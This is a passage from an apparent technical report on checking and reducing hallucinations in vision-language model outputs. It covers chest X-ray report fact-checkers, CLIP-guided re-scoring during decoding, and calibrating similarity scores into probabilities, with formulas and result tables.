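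The new system first converts each sentence into short standard labels, such as "yes, edema" or "no, pneumothorax". "Enlarged cardiac silhouette" and "cardiomegaly" become the same label, so the checker no longer depends on the writer's wording. The conversion is wrong about 3% of the time, mostly because of negation. Another program marks 36 anatomical regions on the X-ray.

The researchers make fake findings by reversing a real finding, substituting another one or moving it to a different place. The largest dataset has 243,311 images, with 1.6 million real findings and 27 million fake ones. The researchers fine-tune a CLIP encoder for chest X-rays to score an image's real findings above its fake ones. A small network then takes the joined image and text vectors and predicts whether the finding is real and which box in the image contains it. Unlike a linear SVM, this network has several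 layers and can compare the image with the text.

The moved findings are puzzling because the network, as the researchers describe it, receives the image and the finding but not the claimed location. "Yes, edema" on the same X-ray would then be labeled real with the correct box and fake with a moved one, so the network would be trained on contradictory labels for the same input.

*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes et al., 2025) reports the results below for this model. Box overlap is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The last column assumes that the test sets have the same proportion of fakes as the full datasets.

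| Dataset | 2023 checker | New checker | Box overlap | Always answering "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome | 84% | 92% | 0.54 | 85% |
| MS-CXR | 78% | 94% | 0.53 | 92% |
| ChestX-ray8 | 81% | 92% | 0.57 | 87% |
| VinDr-CXR | 83% | 90% | 0.49 | 73% |

The new checker is clearly better than the old one, but on MS-CXR it may be only two points better than answering "fake" every time. AUROC would be more informative because it doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes.

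The 2025 paper reports an agreement of 0.997 with the ground truth, where 1 is perfect. The researchers computed an error score for each report, once from the checker's predictions and once from the correct findings, and published the average scores for seven report generators on four datasets. Calculating the agreement from these 28 pairs of averages also gives 0.997, so the figure appears to describe averages rather than single findings. If 30 of 100 findings were false and the checker flagged 30 others, the averages would match perfectly even though every flag was wrong. The result supports using the checker to compare generators, but not to decide which finding to delete.

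The 2024 paper tests deletion directly. The system removes the words for each flagged finding and uses the language model Llama 3.2 to turn what remains into a proper sentence. On 439 X-rays, this raised similarity to the radiologists' reports by an average of 35.6% to 45.1%, depending on the generator. RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical content of two reports, rose from 0.529 to 0.741 for a generator called RGRG. The results were much better than in 2023, when more reports got worse than got better.

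However, the rewriting can leave an error in place. In one published example, the checker flags "no pneumothorax" as false, meaning the X-ray does show one. The system deletes "pneumothorax" from a list of absent conditions, and Llama completes the list with "or other significant abnormalities". The corrected report still rules out a pneumothorax, along with any other significant abnormality. The checker also can't detect findings that the report leaves out.

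### Leakage, new generators and shortcuts

Medical datasets often have several images of the same patient. Chest ImaGenome has about four per patient. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a model may recognize the patient's anatomy or a pacemaker and recall the findings instead of checking the new image. Researchers usually prevent this by putting all of a patient's images in the same set, as Mahmood and colleagues did for their main accuracy tests. The 2024 paper's test of report quality used images from the same hospital collection as the training data, but from a different part of it. The paper does not discuss whether any patients were in both.

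Text can leak from the training set into the test set even when the two sets have no patients in common. In 2023, the fake sentences came from a single pool drawn from all the reports, so the same sentence could appear in both sets with different X-rays. This matters especially for a linear classifier, which can do well by learning which sentences tend to be fake.

The newer checker was trained on altered human reports, not on any generator's output, but it still improved the reports of all six generators in the 2024 study without adjustment. Its performance at unfamiliar hospitals is less clear. The 2024 paper describes training on Chest ImaGenome alone, while the 2025 paper describes using training data from the other datasets as well. Both give the same four accuracy figures, so it is uncertain whether VinDr-CXR, where the checker reached 90%, was new to the model.

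Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, describe a test of whether a checker uses the image, built on the same Indiana collection as the 2023 study. They first inserted errors into the reports, but a model that read only the text scored well. They then left the reports unchanged and formed groups of four pairs. Each group combines two reports with image evidence from two other patients, so that each report fits one patient's evidence and conflicts with the other's. A checker that ignores either the report or the evidence gets exactly half the pairs right. The linear SVM from 2023 could never get all four right, because its scores for the two correct pairs always have the same total as its scores for the two incorrect ones.

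RAD-LINTER checks X-ray reports using an existing image classifier rather than a CLIP-style encoder. The classifier scores each X-ray for nine conditions, and a small language model compares these scores with the report. RAD-LINTER judged 98.5% of X-ray and report pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules. It got all four pairs right in 94.4% of groups, compared with 56.5% for the rules. Because the correct answers came from the classifier's scores and automatic report labels, these results show that the language model reads reports well, but not that RAD-LINTER finds real diagnostic errors.

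The same test works for photographs. A developer could use photos of two similar kitchens, one with a bowl of fruit and one with a mug, and have the trained verifier score the claims "There is a bowl of fruit" and "There is a mug" against both. A verifier that gets all four image-claim pairs right must be using the image.

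## Re-scoring candidates while the text is being generated

A verifier that is too unreliable to delete claims may still be good enough to choose between alternatives, because re-scoring doesn't need an absolute threshold. Choosing during generation also stops one error from leading to others. If the system rejects "A bowl of fruit stands next to the laptop" before the generator continues, the generator can't go on to describe the apples in the bowl.

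In 2024, Deng and colleagues introduced CLIP-Guided Decoding, which re-scores candidate sentences while the text is being generated. In August 2026, Tamjidi and colleagues published Test-Time Hallucination Mitigation (TTH), which does the same for single words.

### Choosing sentences with CLIP-Guided Decoding

Deng and colleagues first checked whether the similarity score could detect false sentences. They had three generators (InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5) describe 1,000 COCO images and 1,000 nocaps images with objects outside COCO's categories. A sentence counted as false if it named an object missing from the annotations. They then compared the similarity score with the average log-probability the generator gave to the sentence's words.

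The similarity score generally had a higher AUROC than the generator's probabilities, especially for later sentences, where the probabilities became less informative. The probabilities were consistently higher on COCO images, which developers often use to train generators, than on the unfamiliar images. Similarity scores changed less between the two collections. Later sentences were also more likely to contain a description's first error, so earlier mistakes don't fully explain their higher error rate.

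CLIP-Guided Decoding keeps *N* drafts of the description and extends them one sentence at a time:

1. The generator samples *M* possible next sentences for each draft.
2. The system scores all the extended drafts.
3. It keeps the *N* drafts with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. When every draft has ended, it returns the one with the highest score.

The method works with sentences because an encoder can't usefully check a fragment such as "A bowl of". For a draft *c* with *T* tokens *w* and *t* sentences *s*, the score is

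$$F(c) = (1-a)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \log p(w_k) + a\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \cos(v, s_i)$$

The first part is the generator's average log-probability per token, and the second is the average similarity between the image vector *v* and each sentence. Deng and colleagues set *N* and *M* to 3 and *a* to 0.99, and used SigLIP as the encoder.

The table shows one step for the kitchen photograph, with a single draft that so far reads "A man sits at a kitchen table with a laptop" (similarity 0.251). The numbers are invented.

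| Possible next sentence | True? | Similarity | Average similarity of draft | Average log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop is open on the table | Yes | 0.243 | 0.247 | −0.40 | 0.241 |
| A bowl of fruit stands next to the laptop | No | 0.221 | 0.236 | −0.30 | 0.231 |
| A grey cat lies on the windowsill | Yes | 0.212 | 0.232 | −0.50 | 0.224 |

The system avoids the bowl only because the generator also produced a safe sentence about something it had already mentioned. The cat, which would have been new information, ranks last, so without the safe sentence the system would have chosen the bowl.

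The generator's probabilities can still affect the choice when *a* is 0.99, because the two parts of the score have very different scales. A similarity gap of 0.02, which is large for an encoder, adds 0.0198 to the score. A log-probability gap of 0.5, which means one draft's tokens are typically about 1.65 times as probable as the other's, adds 0.005. With *a* at 0.5, the same gaps would add 0.01 and 0.25, and the encoder would rarely affect the choice.

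Even so, the probabilities had little effect at a setting of 0.99. When Deng and colleagues removed them, the share of LLaVA-1.5's COCO descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 29.7% to 29.5%, and the shares on two sets of nocaps images rose by about one percentage point. The text probably stays fluent without them because the generator writes every candidate, choosing each token from its five most likely ones.

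### How much it helped LLaVA-1.5

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO images. Greedy decoding, the baseline, always takes the most probable next token.

| Drafts kept (*N*) | Sentences sampled per draft (*M*) | Descriptions with an absent object | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | – | 44.7% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 37.7% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 34.5% | 10.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 29.7% | 19.1 |
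| 3 | 5 | 28.4% | 29.8 |

With the default settings, a third fewer descriptions contained an absent object. The descriptions were only about 4% shorter, so length can't explain much of the improvement. The method also helped on nocaps images with unfamiliar objects, where the share fell from 40.2% to 28.8%. With LLaVA-1.5's own CLIP encoder in place of SigLIP, the share on COCO was 32.8%, still far below 44.7%.

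The descriptions also left out slightly more of what was there, naming 79.0% of the annotated objects, compared with 81.3% for greedy decoding. This fits the kitchen example, in which a safe sentence about the laptop scores higher than a true one about the cat. *HaloProbe* (2026) describes a similar search that estimates the probability that each object in a candidate is real. Its score includes a weight that balances fewer false objects against wider coverage.

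Deng and colleagues also tried their method on MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions that test several skills. LLaVA-1.5 improved on most of the skills, including recognizing objects and reading text, but got worse at spatial questions. This would be expected, since the encoder barely distinguishes "left of" from "right of".

### Choosing single words with TTH

TTH uses CLIP to re-score the object words among the generator's ten most likely tokens, just before the generator picks one. If fewer than two of the ten are object words, it does nothing. Otherwise, it computes a similarity *ℓ* for each object word.

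Similarities and logits have different scales, so TTH stretches the similarities to cover the same range as the logits *z* of the object words:

$$r_w = z_{\min} + \frac{\ell_w - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}\,(z_{\max} - z_{\min})$$

It then measures how uncertain the generator is. If *p* is the generator's probability for each of the *K* object words, rescaled so that they add up to 1, the normalized entropy is

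$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{w} p_w \log p_w$$

This is 0 when the generator is certain of one word and 1 when all the words are equally likely. The new logit is a weighted average:

$$z'_w = H\,r_w + (1-H)\,z_w$$

The encoder therefore has more influence when the generator is unsure, which is when it is more likely to name an object that isn't in the image. Tamjidi and colleagues also tried fixed weights. Weighting the generator and the encoder about equally helped somewhat, but less than the entropy-based weight did, and relying on CLIP alone often made the results worse.

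The next table shows the share of captions with an absent object on COCO images.

| Generator | Greedy decoding | Beam search | TTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4% | 30.1% | 20.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9% | 20.3% | 15.2% |

TTH doesn't seem to achieve this by making the captions vaguer. BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions, was almost unchanged for LLaVA-1.5. On a test of whether captions mention objects that are present and omit those that are absent, accuracy rose from 79.4% with beam search to 80.5%. However, TTH improved only slightly on the best competing method, Nullu, which edits the generator's weights and reached 15.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and 15.6% on mPLUG-Owl2.

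Compared with greedy decoding, TTH and CLIP-Guided Decoding each removed roughly a third of the captions that named an absent object. But with greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 named an absent object in 20.4% of captions in one study and 44.7% in the other, probably because the captions differed in length. These figures therefore don't show whether TTH is better than CLIP-Guided Decoding.

TTH checks only object words, not colours or sizes. It can't help with yes/no questions, because the answer doesn't contain an object word.

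### Why TTH cannot reject every candidate

Suppose the generator has written "Next to the laptop is a" and its likely object words are "bowl", "mug" and "notebook". None of these objects is in the photograph.

| Word | Generator's logit | Similarity | Rescaled similarity | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 14.0 | 0.183 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Mug | 13.0 | 0.191 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Notebook | 12.0 | 0.187 | 13.0 | 12.8 |

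The generator assigns about two-thirds of the probability to "bowl", so the normalized entropy is 0.76 and the encoder has most of the influence. The system replaces "bowl", which is false, with "mug", which is also false.

This problem arises because the rescaling always gives the word with the highest similarity the top logit, whether that similarity is 0.19 or 0.29. It also stretches a similarity difference of 0.008, which could easily be noise, into a logit gap of two. The new logits always stay between the lowest and highest original ones, so TTH can't lower all the object words' logits enough to make the generator end the sentence differently.

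With only two object words, the size of the difference between their similarities has no effect. The word with the higher similarity gets the higher logit and the other gets the lower one, even if the similarities differ by 0.001. It follows from the formulas that the word with the higher similarity wins if the generator gave it at least 11% of the pair's combined probability.

CLIP-Guided Decoding also returns the best candidate it has, even if that candidate is poor. But it compares whole sentences, so one of the candidates may leave out the doubtful object.

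### Tests on newer generators

In tests that compared claims from different images, CLIP scores barely separated true claims from false ones when the claims came from newer generators. This doesn't rule out re-scoring, because some of the variation in scores comes from the scenes, and candidates for a single image might be easier to rank.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LookBack* on one old generator and two newer ones. They sampled 5 or 25 complete responses to each request and kept the one with the highest CLIPScore. The table gives their results on COCO captions as F1 scores, which combine accuracy (how many of the named objects are in the image) with coverage (how many of the objects in the image the caption names). The last column shows what a perfect selector would achieve.

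| Generator | Candidates | Random choice | Highest CLIPScore | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 5 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 84.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 25 | 71.5 | 71.9 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 91.5 |
| InternVL3 8B | 5 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| InternVL3 8B | 25 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 91.7 |

Averaged over the study's four benchmarks, CLIPScore beat random choice by only 0.9 points for LLaVA-1.5, 0.5 for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.3 for InternVL3. Differences this small could be noise, because the results for random choice varied by up to 2.2 points between 5 and 25 candidates, when the number of candidates should not affect them.

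However, the test may understate what CLIP can do. Cho and colleagues scored each response as a whole, and a single false object hardly affects the score of a long text. F1 can also hide a useful reduction in errors if coverage also falls. The averages that Deng and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 imply that CLIP-Guided Decoding raised F1 only from about 84 to 85, although a third fewer descriptions contained an absent object.

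Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search*, used CLIP to choose sentence by sentence on newer generators. They compared this with their own method, which adds a second score. Their system first asks the generator to list the objects in the top, bottom, left and right parts of the image, then favours sentences that resemble the list. On COCO images, the share of captions with an absent object was lower with the list than with CLIP alone:

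- 20.4% instead of 24.0% for Qwen2.5-VL
- 22.2% instead of 24.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision
- 21.2% instead of 22.2% for Phi-3.5 Vision

The comparison doesn't include ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show whether CLIP alone helped. The only clue comes from another experiment, on images that the researchers had altered to confuse vision encoders, where they also ran their method with a single candidate and therefore no selection. CLIP selection helped little, if at all, on these images. With it, the score rose from 46.8 to 47.7 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 76.1 to 78.0 on Llama 3.2, but fell from 62.2 to 61.4 on Phi-3.5.

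The list of objects may not help much on these images either. The method's main results match those with six candidates, although the stated setup uses four. With four, it scored exactly the same as CLIP alone on Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2.

### Why more candidates can make things worse

With more candidates, the pool is more likely to contain a good one. It is also more likely to contain a bad one with an undeservedly high score. Suppose that one candidate in 20 has a flaw that puts it at the top of the ranking, such as a plausible extra object that raises the similarity. The chance that a pool of *N* candidates contains at least one of these is

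$$1 - 0.95^N$$

If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of exploiting a flaw in the score, the chance that at least one does is 23% for 5 candidates and 72% for 25. Selecting from a larger pool can therefore favour texts that exploit these flaws, a problem this report calls over-selection. CLIP is vulnerable to it because adding a plausible falsehood to a caption often raises the caption's score.

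Published results are mixed on whether more candidates help. CLIP-Guided Decoding still improved slightly when it sampled 15 sentences per step instead of 9. With TTH, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 14.3% with 10 candidate tokens to 16.0% with 50. Tamjidi and colleagues suggest that a large pool misleads the encoder and favours the dominant objects in the image. Cho and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, a test of image descriptions, using CLIPScore to choose among its responses. The score fell slightly, from 66.1 with 5 responses to 65.3 with 25, even though the score of the best available response rose from 77.0 to 83.8.

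A selector can also learn the wrong preference from its training data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small linear scorers on the internal states of Qwen3-VL and used them to choose among 16 candidates. One scorer learned to prefer captions written by people over captions written by the generator. It picked captions with more false objects in every test, apparently because it had learned to recognize differences in length and style. Another scorer, trained on the generator's own labelled mistakes, reduced the caption error rate by 5.1 percentage points compared with the generator alone. That scorer did worse on standard benchmarks than the one it replaced, so a developer who relied on benchmark rankings would have chosen the wrong one.

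Cho and colleagues tested whether a selector uses the image by keeping the candidates the same but giving the scorer a randomly chosen photograph. A score based on LLaVA-1.5's confidence in its own words kept all its advantage over random choice on captions and about half of it on short questions, which means much of that advantage did not depend on the image. The same test would work for a CLIP-based selector. If the selector still beats random choice with the wrong photograph, it is choosing partly by wording.

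### Measuring the result with something else

A system that selects texts by their similarity to the image will produce texts with high similarity, whether or not they are more accurate. Deng and colleagues use CLIPScore as one measure of text quality, and their method raised it from 26.9 to 28.0 for LLaVA-1.5. The design almost guarantees this increase, so it shouldn't count as evidence of better descriptions. Measuring with a different encoder only partly solves the problem, because different encoders tend to perform poorly on the same scenes.

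Object annotations give better evidence because the selector never sees them. But they cover only objects, so a selector could reduce false objects while letting through more wrong colours and positions. People also notice differences that these annotations miss. Cho and colleagues compared their new selector with the confidence score. When the two chose different captions, the captions had the same F1 in nearly half the cases. Human judges preferred the new selector's caption in 50.3% of judgements and the confidence score's caption in 35.0%. A builder should have people label a sample of the selected texts, and should report coverage and length along with the error rate.

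### What re-scoring costs in time

With its default settings, CLIP-Guided Decoding takes about five times as long as greedy decoding, mainly because the model generates nine candidates for most sentences in the final text. With one draft and three samples, it takes 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding and gives nearly half the improvement of the default settings. Generating the samples in parallel, if the hardware allows it, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

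TTH takes much less computation because the generator writes the text only once, and it slowed generation by less than a fifth in the published timing test. However, Tamjidi and colleagues ran that test with greedy decoding, while they used beam search, which kept three candidate sequences at once, for the LLaVA-1.5 accuracy results. The published figures therefore don't show how much the more accurate version slows generation.

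Users may notice another delay before any text appears. Many products display text as the generator writes it, but a system with three drafts may still discard the one it is showing, so it has to wait until all three begin with the same sentences or the whole description is finished. With a single draft, the system can display each sentence as soon as it has chosen it.

Unlike TTH, CLIP-Guided Decoding can work without the generator's probabilities, so a developer could use it with a closed model if the service can continue a partly written answer.

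## Turning a similarity score into a probability that the claim is true

Before a system deletes a claim, warns the user about it or sends it to a person, it needs an estimate of the probability that the claim is true. The bowl's similarity score of 0.193 doesn't give that probability. A builder can convert such scores into probabilities through calibration, which compares the scores with labels that someone has assigned to claims as true or false.

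### Why the cosine and the softmax are not enough

A raw cosine is not a probability. In the running example, all ten scores lie between 0.171 and 0.236. The four highest-scoring claims are all correct, so the laptop's 0.236 does not mean that claim has a 24% chance of being true.

CLIP's softmax percentages only compare the texts on offer, as if exactly one of them had to be true. For two texts, at CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, the first gets

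$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-100\,(\cos_1 - \cos_2))}$$

Suppose "a bowl of fruit next to the laptop" scores 0.193 and "a vase of flowers next to the laptop" scores 0.173, but neither the bowl nor the vase is in the photograph. Multiplying the gap of 0.02 by 100 gives 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the bowl gets a probability of 88% and the vase 12%. If the system adds "a laptop on the table", which scores 0.236, the bowl's probability falls to about 1%, although the photograph and the claim about the bowl are unchanged.

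Exactly one of the claims "there is a bowl of fruit" and "there is no bowl of fruit" is true, but CLIP-style encoders handle "no" too poorly for a verifier to get a probability by comparing the two claims' scores.

### What calibration means and how to measure it

A verifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% should be true.

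A reliability diagram shows how well a verifier is calibrated. The builder sorts labelled claims into bins by predicted probability, then plots the share of true claims in each bin against the bin's average prediction. A calibrated verifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the verifier is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With *N* claims in *M* bins, it is

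$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \bar{p}_m - \bar{y}_m \right|$$

where *n* is the number of claims in a bin, *p̄* is their average predicted probability and *ȳ* is the share that are true. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, use ten bins of equal width, which they describe as standard. In classification studies like theirs, *p̄* is the average confidence in the top-ranked class and *ȳ* is the accuracy.

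ECE needs a fair amount of data. If a bin holds 100 claims that each have an 80% chance of being true, the share that are true will differ from 80% by about three percentage points on average, purely by chance. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a bin.

### Temperature scaling, logistic scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides every logit *z* by a number *T* before the softmax:

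$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. According to *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), the usual way to choose *T* is to minimize the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples, which penalizes the model for giving the right answer a low probability. The method fits only one number, so it needs few labels. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the method leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged.

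Temperature scaling works poorly for single claims. With only one CLIP logit, the natural version is a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−100 cos/*T*)). Changing the temperature *T* moves the probabilities closer to or further from 50%, but every claim with a positive cosine stays above 50%. On the ten claims from the kitchen and the street, the best temperature is about 22, which gives every claim a probability between 69% and 75%.

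Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, adds an offset *b* to the slope *a*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(a s + b))}$$

The builder chooses *a* and *b* to minimize the negative log-likelihood, where *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p_i) \right]$$

For the ten claims, this gives *a* = 56.1 and *b* = −10.4.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It finds the values *m* that minimize the squared error, on the condition that a higher score never gets a lower probability:

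$$\min_m \sum_i (y_i - m(s_i))^2 \quad \text{with } m(s_i) \le m(s_j) \text{ whenever } s_i \le s_j$$

The algorithm goes through the claims in order of score and averages neighbouring groups whenever the share of true claims would otherwise fall. The table gives the results of both methods.

| Claim | Similarity score | True? | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop on the table | 0.236 | Yes | 94% | 100% |
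| Man at the table | 0.229 | Yes | 92% | 100% |
| Woman on a bicycle | 0.224 | Yes | 90% | 100% |
| Bakery | 0.215 | Yes | 84% | 100% |
| Bus behind the woman | 0.209 | No | 79% | 60% |
| Cat on the windowsill | 0.204 | Yes | 74% | 60% |
| Bowl of fruit next to the laptop | 0.193 | No | 60% | 60% |
| Two pigeons | 0.188 | Yes | 53% | 60% |
| The cat is grey | 0.181 | Yes | 44% | 60% |
| Traffic light | 0.171 | No | 31% | 0% |

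Ten claims are far too few for either method. The logistic slope of 56 has a standard error of about 43, so the data are consistent with a slope of zero, which would mean the score is unrelated to whether a claim is true. With 400 claims that followed the same pattern, the standard error would be about 7. In a very small set, every true claim can also happen to score above every false one. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, and the verifier gives every claim a probability of 0 or 1 unless the builder adds a penalty for steep slopes.

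Isotonic regression is more flexible and overfits more easily. From a single example, it gives the traffic light a probability of zero of being real. Its ECE on these ten claims is still zero, because it sets each group's probability to the share of true claims in that group. The builder therefore has to measure ECE on claims from images not used for fitting. Even with 50 claims in a group, a probability of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the method needs many hundreds of labelled claims. It also gives all the claims in a group the same probability, which discards their order.

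Logistic scaling is a good default with a few hundred labelled claims. With thousands, isotonic regression is worth trying if the reliability diagram shows that the logistic curve has the wrong shape. Both methods fail if claims with the highest scores are true less often than claims with middling scores, which could happen when long texts score well by listing many objects. Neither method gives a finite-sample guarantee, which requires the conformal methods used to set thresholds.

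### What studies of CLIP have found

Published studies of CLIP's calibration mostly use temperature scaling on image classification. Levine and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted on one dataset would work on others. They fitted it on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name, then used it for three other datasets with different prompts. The table gives the average ECE for some of their encoders. The last column shows the result when they fitted the temperature on labelled images from each test dataset instead.

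| Image encoder | Training data | No scaling | ImageNet temperature | Temperature fitted on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 26.7% | 7.6% | 2.6% |

The borrowed temperature helped in every case, though labels from the test dataset helped more. The best temperature depended on the encoder but barely on the prompt or the dataset. It was about 1.35 for one encoder and 1.55 for another, so both were overconfident.

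*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found the opposite on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its unmodified CLIP was underconfident, since its ECE improved at a temperature near 0.5 and quickly got worse at higher ones. Differences between the encoders may explain the conflicting results, which are a good reason not to copy a temperature from a paper.

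*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 51 unmodified CLIP models, 32 fine-tuned ones and 127 ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers. Earlier work had described CLIP as well calibrated, but it had mainly studied models trained on OpenAI's data. After Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on half of the ImageNet validation set, the unmodified CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. This held even on unusual test sets such as ImageNet-A, a set of images that classifiers tend to get wrong.

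Tang and Chandy Jacob (2025) report in *Language as a Label* that a single temperature works less well for SigLIP than for CLIP, but the evidence is thin. They attribute the difference to SigLIP's training, which scores each image-text pair separately and doesn't make classes compete. They tested 285 photographs of people in three postures (sitting, standing, and walking or running), and SigLIP chose the right one 31% to 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They also give no ECE figures.

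Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) report figures that suggest the opposite in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, an extended version of their study. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a large SigLIP model from 0.07 to 0.04 and that of a comparable CLIP model from 0.06 to 0.05. For the base-size models, it reduced SigLIP's ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 but left CLIP's at 0.06.

All of these results concern choosing one class from a list that always includes the right one. A verifier, by contrast, checks claims that may be false, and a generator's false claims usually suit the scene, whereas wrong classes often look nothing like the image. These ECE figures also cover only the top-ranked class. None of these studies tested whether a curve fitted to labelled claims about one set of photographs would still be accurate on another, so a builder has to test this separately.

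### Why calibration does not improve separation

Logistic scaling with a positive slope leaves the claims in the same order. The false claim about the bowl scored higher than the true claim about the cat's colour, and after calibration it still has the higher probability, 60% compared with 44%. The AUROC is 0.76 before and after calibration.

If a score doesn't help separate true claims from false ones, the fitted slope is zero and every claim gets the base rate, the overall share of true claims. In the example, all ten claims would get 70%. This verifier would be perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true, but it couldn't help anyone decide which claims to remove.

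CLIP does little better than chance on claims from newer generators. Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.516 for CLIP on claims that Qwen3-VL 8B made about photographs. If 90% of the claims are true, and the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a perfectly calibrated verifier with that AUROC would give about 95% of claims a probability between 89% and 91%. With an AUROC of 0.819, which self-verification reached on LLaVA-1.5, that range would run from about 51% to over 99%.

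A low ECE is weak evidence that a verifier is useful, so a builder should report the AUROC with it. The negative log-likelihood is also informative because it reflects both calibration and how well the verifier separates true claims from false ones.

### When the share of false claims changes

A fitted curve includes the base rate of the claims used to fit it. Bayes' rule separates the base rate from the evidence in the score:

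$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid s)}{P(\text{false} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{f(s \mid \text{true})}{f(s \mid \text{false})}$$

Here *f* is how common the score *s* is among true or false claims. The 60% probability for the bowl claim corresponds to odds of 1.51, and the base rate of 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.65, so the score is slight evidence against the claim. If the developer switches to a generator whose claims are true 90% of the time, the prior odds become 9 and the same score gives the bowl claim a probability of 85%. If only 40% of the generator's claims are true, the probability falls to 30%.

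To correct a whole curve, the builder can add a constant to *b*, where *π* is the old share of true claims and *π*′ the new one:

$$b' = b + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

This needs only an estimate of the new share of false claims. If about 10% of claims are false, labelling 200 random claims gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The correction works only if the score distributions for true and false claims both stay the same. A new generator can easily change them. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that false claims from newer generators had higher average scores than those from LLaVA-1.5. The old curve would give such claims too high a probability of being true. Adjusting the base rate would not fix that, so the builder would need to fit a new curve.

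SigLIP's built-in probabilities have the same problem. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, only one text in 32,768 belongs to a given image, so the model learns to give low probabilities. If 70% of the claims being checked are true, correcting for that base rate adds about 11.2 to the logit, which turns an output of 0.01% into 88%. But a plausible false claim fits the image much better than the unrelated captions used in training, so the corrected probability would be too high.

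The base rate can change within one description. *CLOSE* tested four generators and found that about 3% to 8% of the objects mentioned in the first third of a caption were false, compared with 21% to 41% in the last third. Suppose 5% of early claims, 30% of late claims and 20% of all claims are false. If a curve fitted to all positions gives a claim a 60% probability of being true, Bayes' rule changes this to 88% for an early claim and 47% for a late one, provided that true and false claims each have the same distribution of scores at every position. A builder can avoid this assumption by adding the claim's position as a second input when fitting the logistic curve.

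### Separate curves for different types of claim

A curve fitted to all claims together can be accurate on average and wrong for every type of claim. Suppose a sample has 100 object claims, of which 90 are true, and 100 counts, of which 50 are true. Suppose also that the score doesn't help separate true claims from false ones in either group. The pooled curve then gives every claim a 70% probability of being true, which is 20 points too low for objects and 20 points too high for counts. The pooled ECE is zero, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

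Separate calibration curves would give object claims a probability of 90% and counts 50%, but the verifier's scores still wouldn't distinguish true counts from false ones.

Each curve needs its own labelled claims, and rare types may not have enough. One compromise is to fit one slope for all types and a separate offset for each. This assumes that a higher score is equally strong evidence for every type, which is doubtful because encoders handle counts and spatial relations so badly. For those claims, a slope of zero may be more accurate. The verifier would then report the base rate, and the system would send the claim to another kind of checker.

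### How CLOSE sets a threshold without labels

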